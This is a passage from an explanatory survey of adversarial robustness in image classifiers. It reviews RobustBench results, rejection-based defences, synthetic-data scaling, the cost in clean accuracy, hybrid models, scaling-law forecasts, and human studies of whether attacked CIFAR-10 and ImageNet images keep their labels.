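Palumbo and colleagues note that their result passes Tramèr's check because it is below the 79% that the best classifier had reached at 4/255. That figure was only the best result known at the time, although they call it a theoretical upper bound. Tramèr's theorem also applies to a fixed detector, not one that changes with the test images, so passing the check is weak evidence that the evaluation was sound.

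### When the system has to answer

Under robust accuracy with rejection, rejecting an altered image counts as a success, however small the alteration. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign. The car may not know how to react, and a person may have to take over. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can then succeed without causing any wrong labels.

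Chen and colleagues found that CCAT, a method that trains a network to have low confidence on adversarial examples, often rejects images that have been changed only slightly. On MNIST, CCAT had 75.5% robust accuracy with rejection against l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.4, and rejected only 1.82% of clean digits. Yet for 99.3% of the test digits, a perturbation of 0.02 or less was enough to make it reject the image. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, its error rate was 72.3% when rejecting an altered image never counted as an error. The rate rose to 100% when rejecting an image perturbed by up to 0.4/255 did count. Chen and colleagues' own method had an error rate of 42.9% in both cases.

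A designer can choose how much to rely on rejection. Suppose a detector has to avoid accepted errors at every perturbation up to 8/255, and rejects inputs that lie within a chosen distance of the classifier's decision boundary. The analysis by Chen and colleagues then gives these requirements for an image:

| Rejection distance | Distance the image needs from the boundary | Perturbations that still get the right label |
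|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/255 | all up to 8/255 |
| 2/255 | 6/255 | all below 4/255 |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | none guaranteed |

The last row shows Tramèr's converse, which halves the required distance but allows the detector to reject any image that has been altered, even slightly. A system that cannot reject images needs them to be the full 8/255 from the boundary.

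## How much robustness has been achieved, and at what cost

A system that must label every image still gets more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images wrong under attack. In April 2026, the top network on the RobustBench leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the usual budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues presented it in 2024 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

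| Dataset | Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

WideResNet-94-16 has 94 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design, and Swin-L is a large transformer. The l2 and ImageNet scores come from *VanillaBench*, which uses only the accuracy under AutoAttack. These scores may be too high because both networks include MeanSparse.

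MeanSparse is added to a network that has already been trained. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which is meant to remove small perturbations. This also makes the network's response flat around the average, which can mask the gradient. For three networks, RobustBench also lists the result of an adaptive attack that replaces the flat function with a smooth one when computing gradients.

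| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each network scored slightly lower with the added attack than without it. The 75.28% that *VanillaBench* reports for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is therefore out of date, and that model now ranks second. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit such attacks.

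A separate measurement suggests the true figure for ImageNet is near 60%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse. The sample was 1,000 random images, so the margin of error is about three points either way. According to *VanillaBench*, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lack stronger recent ones.

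### Larger networks and synthetic images

The wide network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack. By early 2020, TRADES and early stopping had each raised the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks to about 53%. A network trained with the linearity penalty of Qin, Martens and colleagues reached 52.84%, and a smaller network trained with the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 38.50%.

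Most of the later progress came from training larger networks on more images. Since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, researchers train a generative model on them and use it to produce millions of new labelled images. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three network sizes.

| Network | No synthetic images | 1 million | 100 million | 20 or 50 million from a better generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
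| PreActResNet-18 | – | 56.66% | 58.50% | – |
| WideResNet-28-10 | – | 60.73% | 63.38% | 67.31% (20 million) |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 64.20% | 66.10% | 70.69% (50 million) |

Each column comes from a single paper, but differences between columns also reflect other changes in training. With one million synthetic images, the largest network is 7.5 points more robust than the smallest. Enlarging an already large network from 70 layers to 106 added only 0.4 points, as did replacing the standard 70-layer network with a redesigned one, RaWideResNet-70-16.

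The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number. The largest network scored 4.6 points higher with 50 million images from a newer diffusion model than with 100 million from an older generator. Adding real images from outside CIFAR-10 also helps, and raised WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87% in the 2020 paper behind the first column.

These gains fit the theoretical result that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. They may also come from a reduction in robust overfitting, since a network rarely trained on the same image twice has little opportunity to memorise it. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% robust accuracy with a network trained only on synthetic images, although the image generators were trained on real ones.

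On ImageNet, robust accuracy also rises with model size. Reznik and colleagues list 42.2% for a ResNet-101 with 45 million parameters, 49.7% for a vision transformer with 87 million, and 60.1% and 62.3% for two networks with nearly 200 million. Clean accuracy rises in the same order, from 71.0% to 79.7%. The ResNet was trained on a shorter schedule with weaker augmentation than the others, so size explains only part of the difference.

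Attacking every image adds a lot of computation to training. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training step with a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but seldom give the accuracy of an ordinary network for comparison. *VanillaBench* compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with the most accurate ordinary model on the same dataset, and compares 184 of them with an ordinary model of the same or a related architecture as well. The accuracy gaps are averages in percentage points.

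| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
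| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best ordinary models have 99.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. They often use newer and stronger designs than the robust networks, so the first gap exaggerates how much robustness reduces accuracy. The matched gap is a better estimate, but for 94 of the 184 models, nobody had published an ordinary score for the same architecture, so *VanillaBench* substitutes the score of a related architecture. For example, it compares WideResNet-70-16 with a much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which may understate the accuracy the larger network could reach with ordinary training.

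The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. For the top ten on each of the other datasets, the gap is 21.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 points on ImageNet. The largest gap on CIFAR-10 is 54.8 points, for a network trained so that its robustness could be proved.

A drop of a few percentage points in clean accuracy can mean many more mistakes. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% clean accuracy, so it mislabels 6.3% of unaltered images, nearly 13 times as many as the best ordinary model. Someone who expects few attacks may reasonably prefer the ordinary model, even though its robust accuracy at this attack budget is probably close to zero.

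RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% robust accuracy. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture has 92.16% and 67.73%, so its accuracy on unaltered images is 2.6 points lower. The comparison favors the adversarially trained network, which also trained on 20 million synthetic images. Training the ordinary network on those images might have raised its accuracy on unaltered images.

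Training on synthetic images has reduced the loss of clean accuracy as well as raising robustness. Between the first and last columns of the table of network sizes, the clean accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 rose from 85.29% to 93.25%, and its robust accuracy rose by 13.6 points. Part of the earlier loss therefore came from a shortage of training data. If it had all come from giving up non-robust features, as the theoretical trade-off might suggest, more images of the same kind should not have recovered so much of it.

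CIFAR-100 may be so much harder for the same reason. It has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, leaving 500 for each. However, its classes are also more alike, and the *VanillaBench* averages cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one

Another way to recover clean accuracy is to run a robust and an ordinary network together and mix their class probabilities. If α is the weight of the robust network, then:

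mixed probabilities = (1 − α) × ordinary probabilities + α × robust probabilities

On an unaltered image, the ordinary network is usually right and very confident, so it can correct a hesitant mistake by the robust one. Under attack, the designer has to assume that the ordinary network gives a wrong class a probability of 1. Let m be the robust network's probability for the correct class minus its probability for that wrong class. The mixture keeps the right label if:

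α m > 1 − α

When α = 0.6, m must exceed 0.67. The made-up cases below have only two classes, cat and dog, and the correct label is always "cat".

| Image | Ordinary network, cat | Robust network, cat | Mixture, cat | Mixed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.64 | cat |
| Attacked | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | cat |
| Attacked | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.42 | dog |

The mixture corrects the robust network's mistake in the first case but introduces an error in the last, where the robust network was right but not confident enough. MixedNUTS reduces such errors without retraining either network. Before mixing, it transforms the robust network's scores with a nonlinear function that widens the gap between high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack.

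On RobustBench, MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An earlier hybrid, Adaptive Smoothing, has 95.23% and 68.06%. (*VanillaBench* reports that MixedNUTS has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model, 4.27 points, but this figure matches Adaptive Smoothing.) Both hybrids contain a robust WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. The strongest such network on the leaderboard has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS makes 29% fewer mistakes than that network on unaltered images, but its robust accuracy is about one point lower.

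In the worst case the ordinary network contributes nothing to the defence, so these hybrids recover clean accuracy but don't raise the best robust accuracy. They also have to run two large networks for every image.

### How far more computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more images would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

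loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results.

B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which they measured by FID. This number compares statistics of the synthetic images with those of real ones, and zero is a perfect match. For the remaining loss, with one more fitted constant k, the dependence is:

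E at a given FID = E at FID 0 × (1 + FID)^k

The generators had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. The researchers fitted the main constants to 40 runs on the best generator and the quality terms to runs on three others. The formula accurately predicted results for two generators left out of the fit, but it fitted poorly when they included the worst generator.

According to the formula, ten times as much computation calls for a network and a training set that are each about three times as large. By the same formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images and reached 71.59%. With a larger budget, their biggest network reached 73.71% after training on 300 million different synthetic images, some more than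 once.

Training that network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. With 10²⁵ operations, several thousand times as many, and images at an FID of 1.76, the formula predicts a loss of 0.61. With images of that quality, the loss could never fall below 0.56, however large the network and the training set. With perfect images, the prediction for 10²⁵ operations falls to 0.53 and the limit to 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues converted these losses into accuracies and concluded that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They also put human performance at about 90%, and estimated that training a network to reach it would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors.

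The estimate of 10³⁰ operations assumes that methods stay the same and extrapolates to almost a billion times the compute of the largest run. Small errors in the fitted exponents could change it enormously. The plateau is also uncertain, because the formula assumes one by including a constant E, and the data only determine E's size. An alternative formula, which fitted all the generators, put the lowest possible loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48. The evidence is much stronger for slow growth near today's scores than for any particular ceiling.

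Later models have hardly tested the prediction. The only CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench with a higher AutoAttack score was the version with MeanSparse, and it fell to 73.10%. The lack of higher scores is consistent with slow progress, but the leaderboard has no models newer than 2024, so it could also mean that few people were still submitting.

### Altered images that people also mislabel

The definition of an adversarial example assumes that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption for the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network mislabelled under AutoAttack, including those it already mislabelled without a perturbation. Three members of the research team classified the attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 did the same task. The same three people later classified the clean originals.

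The people labelled about 64% of the difficult attacked images correctly on average, about 25% worse than on the originals. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, as the network did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the difficult images correctly, which gives 85.31% under the same assumption. Neither overall figure is a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the attack targeted the network, not the people or GPT-4.

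Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four classifiers chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. They also state that the label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked images, but that figure is the average human error rate. The attack did not cause all of that error, since the same people mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean originals.

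For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. An attacked horse might look like a dog, for instance. In the rest, people could see no clear object. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the average human score from 90.46% to 96.46%.

If a perturbed image of a horse looks like a dog to people, the benchmark still counts "dog" as wrong, so a classifier can get a perfect score only by giving some answers that no person would. The l-infinity norm permits such images because it limits how much each pixel changes, regardless of what the changes depict together. According to preliminary results by Bartoldson and colleagues, the attacks used in training can also create such images, so adversarial training may teach classifiers some labels that no longer fit.

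This is consistent with the finding that CIFAR-10 classes are far apart, because Yang and colleagues measured distances between unaltered photographs. An altered horse can look like a dog without being close, pixel by pixel, to any photograph of a dog in the dataset. A classifier based on those distances would still label it a horse, and would count as robust even where people disagreed with it.

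The share of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. An attack on an ordinary network causes errors with changes that mean nothing to a person. A robust network resists most of these changes, so the attack is more likely to succeed by adding visible features of another class. Other researchers have found that images made to fool robust networks fool people more often. As networks become more robust, attacks with the fixed budget of 8/255 may become a less reliable test of whether they classify correctly.

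Only three people, all involved in the research, judged the images, so the study gives a rough estimate of how many are invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the sample size and have published some of the images as an online quiz. They also treat the match between human accuracy and the predicted plateau, both near 90%, as support for the scaling law. That support is weak because the people judged images made to fool a network with 73.71% robust accuracy, and a network at the plateau would face different attacked images.

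### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

Some evidence suggests that robust networks rely on features that people recognise. To test the extent of this, Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which two robust networks disagree, then asked people which network was right. They used the four ImageNet networks whose scores appear above, all adversarially trained at a budget of 4/255.

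To make an image, they assigned each of two networks a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. An image generator called BigGAN, which had learned from ImageNet, turned 128 random numbers and a blend of the two classes into a picture. An evolutionary search then adjusted the generator's inputs to make this quantity small:

− ln(first network's probability of "lion") − ln(second network's probability of "race car")

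It approaches zero only if both networks are nearly certain of their different answers. The search uses no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere with it. The researchers obtained three images for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 images in total.

Sixty people recruited online then each chose between the two classes for 168 images and rated their confidence, so every image received ten judgements. The table shows how often these predictors matched an individual person's choice.

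| Predictor | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| Majority of the other people who judged the image | 85.0–86.8% |
| The four networks, on images made to divide them from another network | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four networks, on images made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all images | 60.7–73.2% |

Ambiguous pictures do not explain the agreement of around 50%. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, the four networks agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%.

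The experiment's design forces part of this result. Each image was made so that two of the networks would disagree about it, and every human answer agrees with exactly one of those two, so the average agreement over the four networks has to be about 50%. A single network could still have scored much higher while the others scored lower. When human choices were simulated from one network's probabilities, that network agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. The real experiment therefore shows that people's choices did not closely follow any of the four networks.

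The 17 other networks are a fairer test, because the search did not target them. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time. Pairs of these networks agreed only 67.2% of the time, so the networks do not share an alternative way of categorising the images. Their robust accuracy did not correlate significantly with how well they matched people.

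All 1,008 images come from a search for disagreement, so these percentages would be much higher on ordinary photographs. The study also included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgement. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people usually sided with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

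The networks may still have done what they learned to do, because adversarial training requires a stable label in a small ball around each training image, and most of the generated pictures probably lie far outside all of those balls. People still categorise such pictures consistently, but the training gives a network almost no guidance on where to put its decision boundary between them. Reznik and colleagues suggest that classifiers which also model what the images of each class look like might do better on these pictures, but nobody has yet run this test on such classifiers for ImageNet.
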